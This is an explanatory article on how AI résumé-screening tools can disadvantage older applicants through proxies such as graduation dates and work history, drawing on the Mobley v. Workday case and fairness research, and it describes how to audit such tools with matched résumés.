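# Age discrimination by AI hiring tools that are never given an applicant's age

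## What a screening tool sees and what the law asks of it

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, sorts or rejects job applications before or while a recruiter reads them. In 2024, 492 of the Fortune 500 companies used an applicant tracking system, a program that collects applications and moves them through the stages of hiring, according to Jobscan figures that Rogelberg (2025) cites in *Workday and Amazon's alleged AI employment biases are among myriad 'oddball results'*. Not every tracking system scores, ranks, sorts or rejects applications, so 492 is an upper limit on how many of these companies used screening tools.

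US law forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of protected attributes, such as race, sex, disability and age. Many screening tools have no input field for any of these, and their makers cite this as a reason to think the tools are fair. Workday, a business-software company with more than 11,500 customer organizations by its own count, told HR Dive (2026) that the AI tools it sells to recruiters are "not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as race, age and disability. Workday is the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American lawsuit over such tools, which is still undecided. Whether its statement answers an older applicant's complaint depends on what the software does with a résumé and which kind of discrimination the applicant alleges.

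### From upload to rejection

A hypothetical 54-year-old accountant applies for a job through a company's careers page by uploading a résumé and answering a few questions. The company wrote the job posting and chose what she must send.

An applicant's answers alone may get her rejected. Workday said in a 2025 court brief that a customer can set its recruiting software to reject everyone who says they are unwilling to relocate, and to send the rejection email immediately or after a delay. This involves no AI, since someone at the customer's company chooses the condition and the software applies it.

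If she gets past that, a parser turns her résumé into pieces that a computer can compare. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) describe the parser at Eightfold, the hiring-software vendor where they work. It removes personal details such as the name, location and phone number, sorts the rest into sections (skills, experience, education), and produces a clean list of skills. Their example is a data scientist's résumé, whose opening lines still mention "over a decade of experience" after the personal details are removed.

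The software then compares the application with the job posting. Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from both, measures their overlap, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. This description comes from Workday's answers, quoted in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Other products give a grade. According to Workday's *HiredScore Grades* (2023), a guide for recruiters, candidates who meet or exceed the basic requirements get an A, and those who do not meet them get a D.

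In principle, a recruiter then decides. The HiredScore guide suggests listing the top grades first when there are many candidates, and filtering by grade, though it also warns that someone with a C or D might be a great fit. Workday's brief describes some customers who review every application individually, others who sort applicants into groups and send mass rejections, and others who open only the applications of people recommended by someone they know.

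So a low grade does not by itself reject the accountant. But if 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50, a C has the same result as a rejection, even though nobody has decided anything about her in particular. A tool can therefore keep an applicant from being considered even if it "does not make hiring decisions", as Workday also says of its own. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the Mobley case, took the same view in the 2025 order, reasoning that the applicants' theory is that the software participates in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection.

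### Rules, trained models and prompted models

The relocation question is a rule-based filter, meaning the employer chooses a condition and the software enforces it. Such filters can be harsh, but anyone with access to the settings can read the rule and ask whom it excludes.

A trained model is harder to inspect, because nobody writes its rule down. Its makers give it past applications, each with a training label, which is the past outcome the model should predict, such as "was interviewed". Training then identifies which features of an application went with that outcome. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), a product guide from another vendor, describes this process in unusual detail. An employer can click a button to have the grader learn from the employer's own past recruiting data. The grader treats candidates whom recruiters moved forward as positive examples and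 those they declined before any interview as negative ones. Learning for a given job typically starts once there are 20 of each. Until then, the grade depends on how closely the application matches the job description.

Dayforce removes candidates' names before grading, to avoid bias. It also compares each candidate's total work history with that of past candidates. Employers cannot change the factors used in grading. Dayforce's stated reason is consistency, which is reasonable, but an employer that doubts the work-history comparison can't switch it off and keep the rest.

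The newest approach is to give the posting and the résumé to a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with written instructions to rate the fit. The model has not been trained on that employer's hiring, so its criteria come largely from the prompt rather than from past outcomes. Anzenberg and colleagues print a sample prompt with six criteria. One covers how long the candidate has held relevant roles and whether their seniority matches the posting, with more weight on recent experience. The prompt ends with an instruction, in capital letters, not to judge candidates on protected attributes "such as" nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status and race. The list omits age. The words "such as" leave room for it, and this is one prompt in one paper, but it shows how easily age can be overlooked, even in an instruction about fairness.

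Some products don't fit neatly into one of these types. Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract and compare skills, but it is not clear from the public record how much past hiring shaped it. The lawsuit also challenges Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job opening, and Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. If that is right, a finding about one feature at one employer is weak evidence about another feature at another employer.

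### What "never sees age" can mean

In the weakest sense, a tool is "never given an applicant's age" if the application form doesn't ask for age or date of birth. The résumé can still contain clues to the applicant's age, such as a line that reads "BA, 1994".

In other cases, someone holds the information but keeps it from the model. Eightfold's researchers had candidates' self-reported race and gender but didn't give them to any model, and used them only afterwards to compare results between groups. A firm that works this way can check its own tool, while one that never collected the attribute must first find it out some other way.

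In the strictest sense, a tool is never given an applicant's age only if it also receives no graduation years, job start and end dates, or anything else from which a reader could work out an age. Neither Eightfold's account of its masking nor Dayforce's guide mentions removing dates, and a grader that compares total work history needs them or something equivalent.

Applicants sometimes remove these details themselves. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, testified that he sometimes left the dates of his education off his résumé because employers might use them to work out his age. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, testified that she always omits dates when she can. A third, Richard Lieb, sent a résumé with a degree from 2015 and no job before 2017. All three say they are over 40. Workday's lawyers put these details in their brief, and they complicate the plaintiffs' account, since a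 tool cannot mark someone down for a date the résumé omits. It might still respond to a long list of jobs, a senior title or a phrase like the data scientist's "over a decade".

Such details are proxies, meaning permitted information that goes with a protected attribute closely enough to stand in for it. Most people who take a bachelor's degree straight after school finish at about 22, so the accountant's "BA, 1994" puts her in her mid-fifties in 2026. Work history is a good proxy only when it is long. Someone with 25 years of full-time work since leaving school at 18 must be at least 43, while someone with five years may be 25, or may be 50 and have raised children, changed countries or cut the résumé down to the last two jobs.

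Attributes other than age also have proxies. HR Dive reports that the Workday plaintiffs, in an amended complaint of March 2026, alleged that employment gaps and medical leave commonly go with conditions such as cancer and asthma. A tool can use a proxy that nobody chose on purpose, as long as the information is in the application.

Workday's statement fits the two weaker senses. The company says in more detail, in *Demystifying AI in Hiring*, that the tools look only at the qualifications listed in an application and compare them with those the employer has asked for. But 25 years of experience is a qualification, and it is also a fairly reliable sign that the applicant is over 40. The complaint is about the tools' results, while Workday's statement describes their inputs, so the statement could be accurate whether or not one of the tools gave such applicants lower scores.

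Workday also makes a claim about results, writing in *Trust by Design* that there is no evidence that its AI harms protected groups. For age, the worth of that claim depends on whether anyone has compared results for older and younger applicants, which requires knowing their ages.

### Treatment and impact

The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects only people aged 40 and over. It forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's age", but allows distinctions based on "reasonable factors other than age".

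Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking a law like this. The first, disparate treatment, is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, and it requires intent. A manager commits it if he sees that the accountant is 54 and rejects her because he wants somebody younger.

An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate, if a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the employer cannot legally justify it. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, gave Rogelberg the example of an AI tool that an employer builds with no wish to discriminate, but that screens out applicants who are overwhelmingly over 40. Courts disagree about whether job applicants, and not only employees, can bring this kind of claim under the ADEA. Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, but two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot.

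To show disparate treatment, the accountant would have to argue that the company rejected her because of her age, which is hard if neither the software nor anyone at the company knew it. But a manager who wants a young team could discriminate on purpose without handling an age, by setting a filter to reject anyone who earned a degree before 2000.

The lack of an age field does little to settle a disparate impact claim, because the claim depends on the tool's results. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. Suppose the tool passes 60 of 300 applicants over 40 and 200 of 500 younger applicants. The selection rates are then 20% and 40%. Calculating them requires knowing which applicants were over 40, even if the tool didn't have that information.

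The Eightfold study provides an example involving race. Anzenberg and colleagues ran about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings through Match Score, their company's trained model, and several general language models. None of the models were given the candidates' race. The researchers then calculated the share of each racial group that scored at or above a cut-off, the median score. With GPT-4o, the share ranged from 59.3% of Native American candidates to 76.6% of Asian candidates. With Match Score, it was between 64.3% and 67.2% for every racial group.

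Eightfold sells Match Score, so it has an interest in that comparison. A gap in selection rates also does not prove unfairness, since groups may differ in how well their members suit the jobs they apply for. Still, both models were given the same masked résumés, without applicants' race, and produced very different gaps. Leaving out race therefore does not explain why Match Score's rates were close together. The study did not compare candidates by age.

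A researcher can use any model and a set of invented résumés to test whether a tool can score older applicants lower without being given their ages. Whether a particular tool, with the settings a particular employer chose, did so to the people who applied there is a separate question, and answering it requires the tool's results and the applicants' ages. In the Mobley case, after more than three years of litigation, Workday says that the data the two sides have exchanged contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age.

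## How a model without an age field can still score older applicants lower

A model that never receives an applicant's age can score older applicants lower only if something in the application correlates with age and also affects the score. The accountant's "BA, 1994" correlates with age. Whether it affects her score depends on how the model came to weigh its inputs, and the year could end up counting against her in four main ways.

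### Résumé details that go with age

Most résumés contain several clues to the applicant's age, and some are much stronger than others.

| Detail | Link to age | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | People who go to college straight from school mostly finish at about 22 | The applicant studied later in life, or lists only a recent master's degree |
| Date of the first job listed | Most people start work between 16 and 25 | The applicant lists only the last ten or fifteen years |
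| Total years of experience | 25 years of full-time work puts almost anyone over 40 | A short total fits a 25-year-old, or a parent returning to work at 50 |
| Number of employers | The count can only go up | Contractors collect many employers early, while some people stay with one for decades |
| Dated software | WordPerfect or Lotus Notes suggests office work in the 1990s | Some young programmers maintain old systems |
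| First name | Fashions change: Jennifer was the top name for American girls born from 1970 to 1984 | Many names never go out of fashion |
| Email provider | An AOL address suggests someone who went online in the 1990s | Plenty of older applicants use Gmail |

Dates are the strongest clues because they let a reader calculate an age instead of guessing it, and a résumé is more or less a timeline of school and work. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how language models infer private facts from people's writing, includes a prompt that asks for a person's age and lists the evidence the model may use: statements of age, school and career timelines, children's ages, retirement and other concrete signs of a life stage.

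A résumé without dates can still hint at the applicant's age through its wording. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) built models that sort résumés into junior, mid-level and senior. They used real résumés and invented ones, some of which understated or overstated the candidate's seniority. The best model was right 90.6% of the time, and a simple word-based model was right 81.2% of the time. Seniority is only a rough guide to age, since a 33-year-old can be a director and a 55-year-old who has changed careers can be a junior. But an applicant who leaves out dates, as some of the Workday plaintiffs did, may still seem senior because of job titles and descriptions of the work.

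First names and email providers are weaker clues to age, and many tools never receive them. Eightfold's parser removes names. Where names remain, they can reveal information that a site has stopped collecting. In September 2021 the Danish job site Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender so that recruiters could not take these into account. Researchers later worked out most users' gender from their first names to check the site for gender bias (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026).

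Career gaps need more careful interpretation than anything else in the table. An applicant may have a gap because they raised children, looked after a parent, fell ill, lost a job, emigrated or went back to school. Some of these reasons are more closely associated with other protected attributes than with age. Women do more of the caregiving, and the Workday plaintiffs' amended complaint links gaps to illness, and so to disability.

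Older applicants are more likely to have had a career gap partly because they have had more years in which one could occur. Suppose people have a 3% chance each year of starting a gap of six months or more. After five years, 14% will have had at least one gap, and after thirty years, 60% will. A tool that counts every gap in a career will therefore find more of them among older applicants, even if older people are no more likely than anyone else to have one in a given year. A tool that looks only at the last five years would not have this problem. Anyone who finds that a tool marks down gaps should compare its results by sex and disability as well as age before deciding whom the penalty affects.

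Race has its own proxies. A postcode is one, because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes how some banks and insurers once exploited this on purpose by refusing to serve mainly African American areas, a practice known as redlining. First names and degrees from historically Black colleges are also proxies for race.

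Intuition is a poor guide to which details reveal the most, though. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing information predicted race better than postcodes did. The list above is a reasonable place to start, but someone has to measure how much a particular tool's inputs reveal about age.

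### Predicting age from the tool's inputs

Computer scientists use the term redundant encoding when a developer removes an attribute but the remaining data still effectively contain it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list discrimination based on redundant encoding among the practices they want to prevent. They describe it as replacing an explicit test for a protected attribute with another that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". They call this a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the idea of ignoring attributes such as sex or race.

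Their example is a Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in almost certainly won't hide that he is gay, because his friends' profiles reveal it. They add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. But they had in mind months or years of online activity, and a résumé of a page or two contains much less information.

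A tester can measure how much a résumé reveals about an applicant's age by training a separate model to predict age from it. She needs past applications from people whose ages she knows, and she gives the age model exactly what the scoring model receives, without anything the parser removes. She trains the age model on most of these applications, then compares its predictions for the remaining applicants with their true ages.

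She can report the result as an average error in years, or as R-squared, the share of the variation in applicants' ages that the predictions account for. An R-squared of 0 means the second model does no better than guessing the average age for everyone, and 1 means it is always right. The ADEA protects only people aged 40 and over, so it also makes sense to report how well the model separates them from younger applicants.

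Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) ran this kind of test for gender in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They first matched men's and women's résumés in pairs with the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and no more than two years' difference in experience. This left 348,000 résumés and stopped the classifier from simply learning that men and women tend to hold different jobs.

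They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

A simple word-based classifier scored 0.85 on the full résumés. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered the score to 0.78. Then removing words such as "waitress" and "salesman" lowered it to 0.75, and removing hobbies as well made no difference to two decimal places. BigBird, a language model designed for long documents, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The most predictive words included "forklift" for men and "ballet" for women, but also ordinary adverbs such as "safely" for men and "collaboratively" for women.

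The answer depends on the tester's model as well as on the résumés. A tester who used only the word-based classifier would have found less than one who used BigBird, and a newer model might find still more. The tester's model should be at least as capable as the one inside the tool.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the most predictive words, thousands at a time. BigBird's gender score was 0.72 with 10,000 words gone and 0.54, close to guessing, with 40,000 gone. They didn't retrain the classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have done better. They also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. Its performance held up until the gender score fell to about 0.7, but it was useless once they had hidden gender completely.

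Parasurama and Sedoc did not test for age. None of their removal steps targeted dates, and the sample input they print includes a degree dated May 2015, so an age classifier would have had plenty of clues. Anyone repeating the test for age should not match older and younger applicants on years of experience, because matching would remove one of the main clues. But the test must still account for older people applying for more senior jobs, since a model could predict age quite well from the job title in the posting. Measuring accuracy separately among applicants for the same posting solves this. Parasurama and Sedoc did this too, and their score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

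The tester will also want to know which inputs reveal age. They can remove inputs one after another and measure how far accuracy falls, but the order of removal can make the results misleading. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups to 100 invented Singaporean résumés. Language models identified the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.925 and 0.997. The researchers then removed the hobbies, the volunteering, the activities and finally the languages. One model's score stayed high until the languages were removed, when it dropped to 0.130.

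This suggests that the languages gave ethnicity away. But the experiment removed them last, when no other cues were left, so it could not show what the hobbies and activities would have revealed without them. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this by giving every candidate the same language, English, and varying only community work, activities and interests. The models still identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average.

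If a tool receives both a graduation year and the length of the work history, removing the work history may barely reduce accuracy, because the graduation year carries much of the same information about age. Work history could still lower older applicants' scores in a tool that receives no graduation year. It is safer to test by removing each input alone, and then in combinations.

Results for one attribute are a poor guide to results for another. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of anonymised German résumés written by language models, found that a small and stable set of words gave away gender, while the signs of ethnicity were weak. Cheng and colleagues found that even a very large amount of data can reveal less than people expect. They tested whether more than 1,000 details from the records of about 5.2 million American patients, such as insurance plans, allergies, vital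 signs and diagnoses, would help to predict a patient's race. The details added little to what could already be predicted from names and addresses.

Details in real records overlap, which weakens the usual argument that enough data will reveal anything, because that argument depends on each new detail adding independent information. In résumés, the first job date, total experience and number of employers largely repeat what the graduation year already shows. This overlap is only mildly reassuring for age, because one date may be enough to reveal it.

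### Revealing age without using it

If a tester finds that the second model can predict applicants' ages to within three years, the tool could treat older applicants differently. The finding doesn't show that the tool does so, because it may give the information about age no weight.

In Chen and Xiao's experiment, every model identified the candidate's ethnic group every time when the cues were obvious. But any effect shared by the minority backgrounds changed the models' suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The test was fairly easy to pass, since every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the models shortlisted everybody. Chen and Xiao also warn that their measures may be too coarse to detect faint effects. Tan and colleagues used a similar design and found that some groups did better than others. Models seem to use what they can infer about a candidate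 only some of the time.

The prediction test is more conclusive when the result is negative. If a capable second model cannot predict age at all from the tool's inputs, the tool's scores can't vary with age, because the tool calculates them from the same inputs. But this result is unlikely as long as résumés contain dates. If the second model can predict age, the tester still has to find out whether the inputs that reveal age affect the score.

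### Learning from recruiters who marked older people down

Training labels are one possible link between age and a model's scores. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the problem to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law. Training treats the labels in the examples as correct. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too, and so discriminate against Black applicants without any information about race.

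Amazon abandoned a résumé model that had a similar problem with gender. According to Parasurama and Sedoc, the model was not given applicants' gender, but it had learned from past hiring to prefer résumés with words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

Labels can also mislead when no recruiter was prejudiced. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer with only a few older employees, who do excellent work but have different credentials from their younger colleagues. A model trained on this workforce mostly learns what success looks like among younger employees. Small samples make this worse. Dayforce's grader typically needs 20 successful candidates, and if only two of them are over 50, it has very little data for learning what a good older candidate looks like.

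In a simplified case, it is possible to calculate exactly how much of the age penalty remains when a developer removes age but leaves its proxies in. In this example, past recruiters rated applicants on a five-point scale according to skill, but subtracted 0.02 points for each year of age. A 55-year-old therefore received a rating half a point lower than an equally skilled 30-year-old.

In this example, applicants' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 144. The developer removes age from the data but keeps a measure of skill and the number of years since graduation. Years since graduation equals age minus 22, plus random noise because not everyone graduates at 22. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 years, so its variance is 25, and the variance of years since graduation is 144 + 25 = 169.

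The developer fits a linear model to the old ratings. Some of the variation in years since graduation is unrelated to age, so an applicant who graduated one year earlier is on average only 144/169, or 0.85, of a year older. The model therefore subtracts 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017 points for each year since graduation. Each extra year of age adds, on average, one year since graduation, so the score falls by 0.017 points per year of age, which is 85% of the recruiters' penalty.

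Suppose the developer also removes the graduation year and leaves only the length of the work history. Work history tracks age less closely, with a noise standard deviation of 8 years and so a variance of 64. The surviving share is 144/(144 + 64), or 69%. If both inputs remain and their noise is unrelated, the model can combine them to estimate age better than it could from either alone. The best combination has a noise variance of 1/(1/25 + 1/64), or about 18, so the surviving share is 144/(144 + 18), or 89%.

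| What the model receives besides skill | Share of the penalty that survives | Gap between equally skilled 30- and 55-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Age itself | 100% | 0.50 points |
| Years since graduation and length of work history | 89% | 0.44 points |
| Years since graduation | 85% | 0.43 points |
| Length of work history | 69% | 0.35 points |
| None of these | 0% | 0 points |

The table also shows that removing one of two overlapping proxies can have little effect, because the other carries much of the same information. When the model has both, removing work history lowers the surviving share only from 89% to 85%, even though work history alone would preserve 69%.

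The surviving share equals the R-squared from predicting age with these inputs. In effect, the model replaces each applicant's age with its best estimate from the proxies and subtracts 0.02 points for each year of that estimate. The surviving share is therefore the average rise in the estimate for each additional year of true age, which equals the covariance of the estimate with age divided by the variance of age. The errors of a least-squares estimate are uncorrelated with the estimate, so its covariance with age equals its own variance. Dividing that variance by the variance of age gives R-squared.

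The prediction test can therefore do more than show that age leaks. If the recruiters who produced the labels penalised age, the R-squared is roughly the share of that penalty the tool has inherited. An R-squared of 85% does not mean the tool has inherited a penalty if the recruiters never applied one.

The 85% is an average, and the penalty varies among people of the same age. Take two equally skilled 54-year-olds, one of whom graduated at 22 and the other at 32. The recruiters marked them down equally, but the model deducts 0.17 points more from the one who graduated at 22, because it penalises years since graduation and has no data showing that the two are the same age.

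The calculation assumes that the model is linear and has plenty of data, and that the noise in the proxies is unrelated to age or skill. A more flexible model could pick up curved relationships between the proxies and age. The relevant R-squared would then come from the best prediction, linear or curved, and can be higher than the linear one but never lower. Many real tools learn from yes-or-no labels, such as "was interviewed", and developers often shrink a model's weights to make it more stable. In those cases R-squared is a rough guide to the surviving share.

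The assumption that skill is unrelated to age matters most. Suppose skill rises with age by 0.01 points a year, and the tool has no direct measure of it. Years since graduation is then a proxy for both skill and the recruiters' penalty. The two effects partly cancel, and the score falls by only about 0.0085 points per year of age. The gap would be half as large, although the recruiters were as prejudiced as before. If skill fell with age, the gap would be larger than prejudice alone could explain.

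### A proxy that also predicts performance

Older applicants can also score lower when the labels are fair, if a detail correlated with age does predict job performance. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a rational decision and also "happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". Eliminating prejudice does not solve this problem, and they conclude that addressing it would require rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

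In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because residential segregation meant that distance could also be closely tied to race. Other companies have used it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a factor must correlate with a protected attribute before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be before an employer may use it anyway.

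A software company might train a model on the results of a fair coding test. The test uses a programming language that most universities started teaching ten years ago, so recent graduates do better. The model then gives lower scores to people who graduated long ago, including a 54-year-old who learned the language last year. If the model had a direct measure of who knows the language, it would rely much less on graduation year.

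Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful to the employer at least partly because of that unequal effect. This can happen without anyone intending it, when the protected attribute itself helps predict what the employer wants.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish cases by why an attribute predicts an outcome. It may cause the outcome directly, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease. It may stand in for something that nobody can measure well, as a young driver's sex stands in for careful driving. Or it may stand in for something measurable that the tool has no data on. If a job requires tall people and the tool has no data on height, sex and its proxies will help predict who does well. Supplying the missing data removes the need for the proxy only in this last case. Their example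 involving age is harder to fix, since it links age and years since graduation to how comfortable someone is with learning new technology, which is difficult to quantify.

Their definition suggests a statistical check, which is to add the protected attribute to the model and see how the proxy's weight changes. In the worked example, adding age back would reduce the weight on years since graduation from −0.017 to zero, and age would take over the full −0.02, because years since graduation had been useful only as a stand-in for age. At the software company, years since graduation would keep some weight because it matters there when people studied. A 50-year-old who graduated three years ago has the same advantage as a 25-year-old who did. The check requires the applicants' ages and the training data, so in practice it is mostly vendors, and experts who get access through a lawsuit, who can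 run it.

Prince and Schwarcz think age itself almost certainly helps to predict what some employers want, because older hires have fewer working years left and may take more medical leave. They support this with a 1990 law review article on the cost of older workers, not data on how recent hires turned out. But a model that predicts who will still be in the job in two years might well favour older applicants, if younger ones change jobs more often.

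They also argue that AI systems will inevitably find proxies for a forbidden attribute when it is predictive and nothing else captures the same information. "Inevitably" seems too strong given what Cheng and colleagues found, since a model can use only the proxies in its data. But when the data include graduation dates, even a simple model can find a proxy for age.

### Caps, recency weights and gap penalties

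A tool can also disadvantage older applicants because of a choice its designers or the employer made, rather than something it learned from data. For example, an employer might ask for three to seven years of experience, perhaps expecting that people with more will want higher pay or leave out of boredom, and the tool deducts points for anything above seven. Nearly everyone who has spent a whole career in the field has more than seven years, as do many 35-year-olds, but hardly anyone under 28 does.

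An experience cap can also arise without anybody setting one. A grader like Dayforce's uses past candidates' work histories as its standard. If the successful candidates mostly had five to eight years of experience, an applicant with 25 may be a poor match, depending on how the comparison treats extra years.

Recency weighting gives more credit for recent work than for old work, as the sample prompt from Eightfold's researchers does. This makes sense because skills fade and tools change. The effect on older applicants depends on how steeply the credit falls. Suppose a year of relevant work loses half its credit every five years. Someone with eight years of relevant work up to the present gets credit equal to 4.8 years of current experience, and someone with thirty years gets 7.1. The longer career still scores higher, but its extra 22 years add only 2.3 years of credit.

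This rule most hurts applicants whose most relevant work ended years ago. Twenty years in exactly the right job, ending ten years ago, count as 1.7 years, slightly less than the rule gives someone who has spent just the last two years in such a job. The applicant might be a former engineer who has spent the past decade in management and wants to return. A 30-year-old cannot have this problem because they are too young to have twenty years of relevant work that ended a decade ago.

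A penalty for employment gaps at any point in a career affects older applicants more often, because they have had more years in which a gap could occur. Penalizing only recent gaps avoids this, but it still lowers the scores of parents or cancer patients whose gaps are recent.

Choices like these are usually written in the settings or the prompt, so a tester who suspects one should ask to see both before building a statistical model.

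### Associations that a language model learned from text

A general language model that rates résumés from a prompt may have no labels from the employer and no experience cap, but its training text includes a good deal about older workers. If job advertisements, articles and forum posts in that text often pair youth with energy, or long careers with an unwillingness to change, the model may reproduce those associations when a résumé contains clues to age.

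Writing style can also suggest an applicant's age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six language models misattributed writers' ages, notes that in ordinary text, formal style and older authors often do go together. A model that has learned this pattern could associate a formal covering letter with an older applicant. It could also mark down a young applicant for writing like an older one.

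Developers have had some success in reducing models' response to the most obvious cues. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models score résumés after changing the candidates' names and colleges. In most of the newer models, names that suggested race or gender had little or no effect. The type of college still affected scores in some occupations, and the share of those occupations rose from 20% to 40% between versions in the Llama family. By analogy, a model might ignore the words "aged 54" and still respond to "BA, 1994", though the study did not test this.

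Associations can also run in unexpected directions. In several of the older models that Iso and colleagues tested, graduates of historically Black colleges often scored higher than Ivy League graduates. Text about older workers also contains praise for their experience and reliability, so a model could score them higher for some jobs and lower for others.

Asking the model for its reasons does not help much. Tan and colleagues found that when they required a short explanation before each verdict or score, the differences between groups did not consistently shrink, and for some models they grew. They also cite earlier work in which models gave plausible reasons for biased decisions without mentioning the actual cause.

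Someone testing a model like this has no training labels to inspect and usually can't add age and refit the model. She can change the age clues on a résumé, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

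## How to test a screener with matched résumés, and what such tests have found

In a paired-résumé test, a tester sends a screener résumés that are alike in all but one detail and compares the results. Economists devised the method to test human employers, sending invented applications to real job advertisements and counting who got a call back. It works even better on software, because a tool can score thousands of invented applicants in an afternoon and a tester with access can read each score instead of waiting for callbacks.

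### Running the test

The tester starts with real job postings, because a tool may treat the same detail differently for a cashier and an accountant. A good design to copy is that of Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* whether 14 language models treat Black and White applicants alike. They took about 6,000 entry-level American postings and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, past jobs, age and gender, and differed only in the name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

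To test for age discrimination, the tester changes a clue to age instead of a name. She might change the accountant's "BA, 1994" to "BA, 2014", lengthen the work history, or insert a career gap. She should change one of these at a time, or she won't know which one changed the score. A two-year gap also removes two years of experience, so she should compare that résumé with one that has the same total experience and no gap.

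The tester can vary names, templates and hobbies from pair to pair, as long as she assigns them at random. She should also use the employer's parser and instructions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had five models read matched résumés in one of two recruiter roles, because earlier research had found that a role can expose biases that direct questions do not.

Test results can also depend on whether the tool scores applicants singly or ranks them against each other. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried both in *FAIRE*, using résumés altered to suggest different races. When GPT-4o-mini scored résumés one at a time, the averages for five racial groups all fell between 4.38 and 4.43, which alone would make the model look close to neutral. But when it ranked résumés in batches of five, the average rank ran from 1.7 for Black applicants to 4.3 for Native Americans, with 1 the best. The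 ranked résumés came from different originals, so this comparison is less controlled than one between matched résumés.

If the tool returns a score, the tester averages the difference within pairs. If it returns only pass or fail, the tester subtracts the number of pairs in which only one group's applicant passed from the number in which only the other's did, then divides by the total number of pairs. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs, and 22,628 got matching answers. In 953 pairs only the White-sounding name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-sounding name did. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

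McNemar's test checks whether a split that uneven could be due to chance. The tester takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1, squares the result and divides by the sum of the counts. That gives 509²/1,396, or about 186. If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only one time in twenty. The four pairs that shared each posting were not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

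If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as they did here, a test needs roughly 1,000 pairs from separate postings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Detecting a half-point gap with the same probability takes roughly 18,000.

A tester also needs to know how much the tool's decisions change for reasons unrelated to the candidates' qualifications. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote invented résumés without changing the qualifications. They added padding, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, or imitated the formatting errors that PDF converters produce. Small open language models changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of their decisions about which of two candidates was better. Some of those changes were only to or from a tie, and larger models may be more consistent.

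Age bias would show up as changed decisions that mostly favour the younger version of a résumé. If changing a date on a résumé from 1994 to 2014 alters 30% of decisions, that alone is not evidence of age bias, since changing the bullet points might have done the same. It therefore makes sense to include some pairs that differ only in formatting and compare the effect of age with the effect of formatting.

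### Equal experience looks odd, and unequal experience confounds the test

A tester can change the name on a résumé and the rest will still be believable. Age is harder to change, because a 54-year-old has normally worked longer than a 34-year-old. If both résumés list ten years of experience, a reader will wonder what the older applicant did for the other twenty. If the older applicant's résumé lists thirty years, the two applicants differ in experience as well as age, and the tester can't tell which difference the tool responded to.

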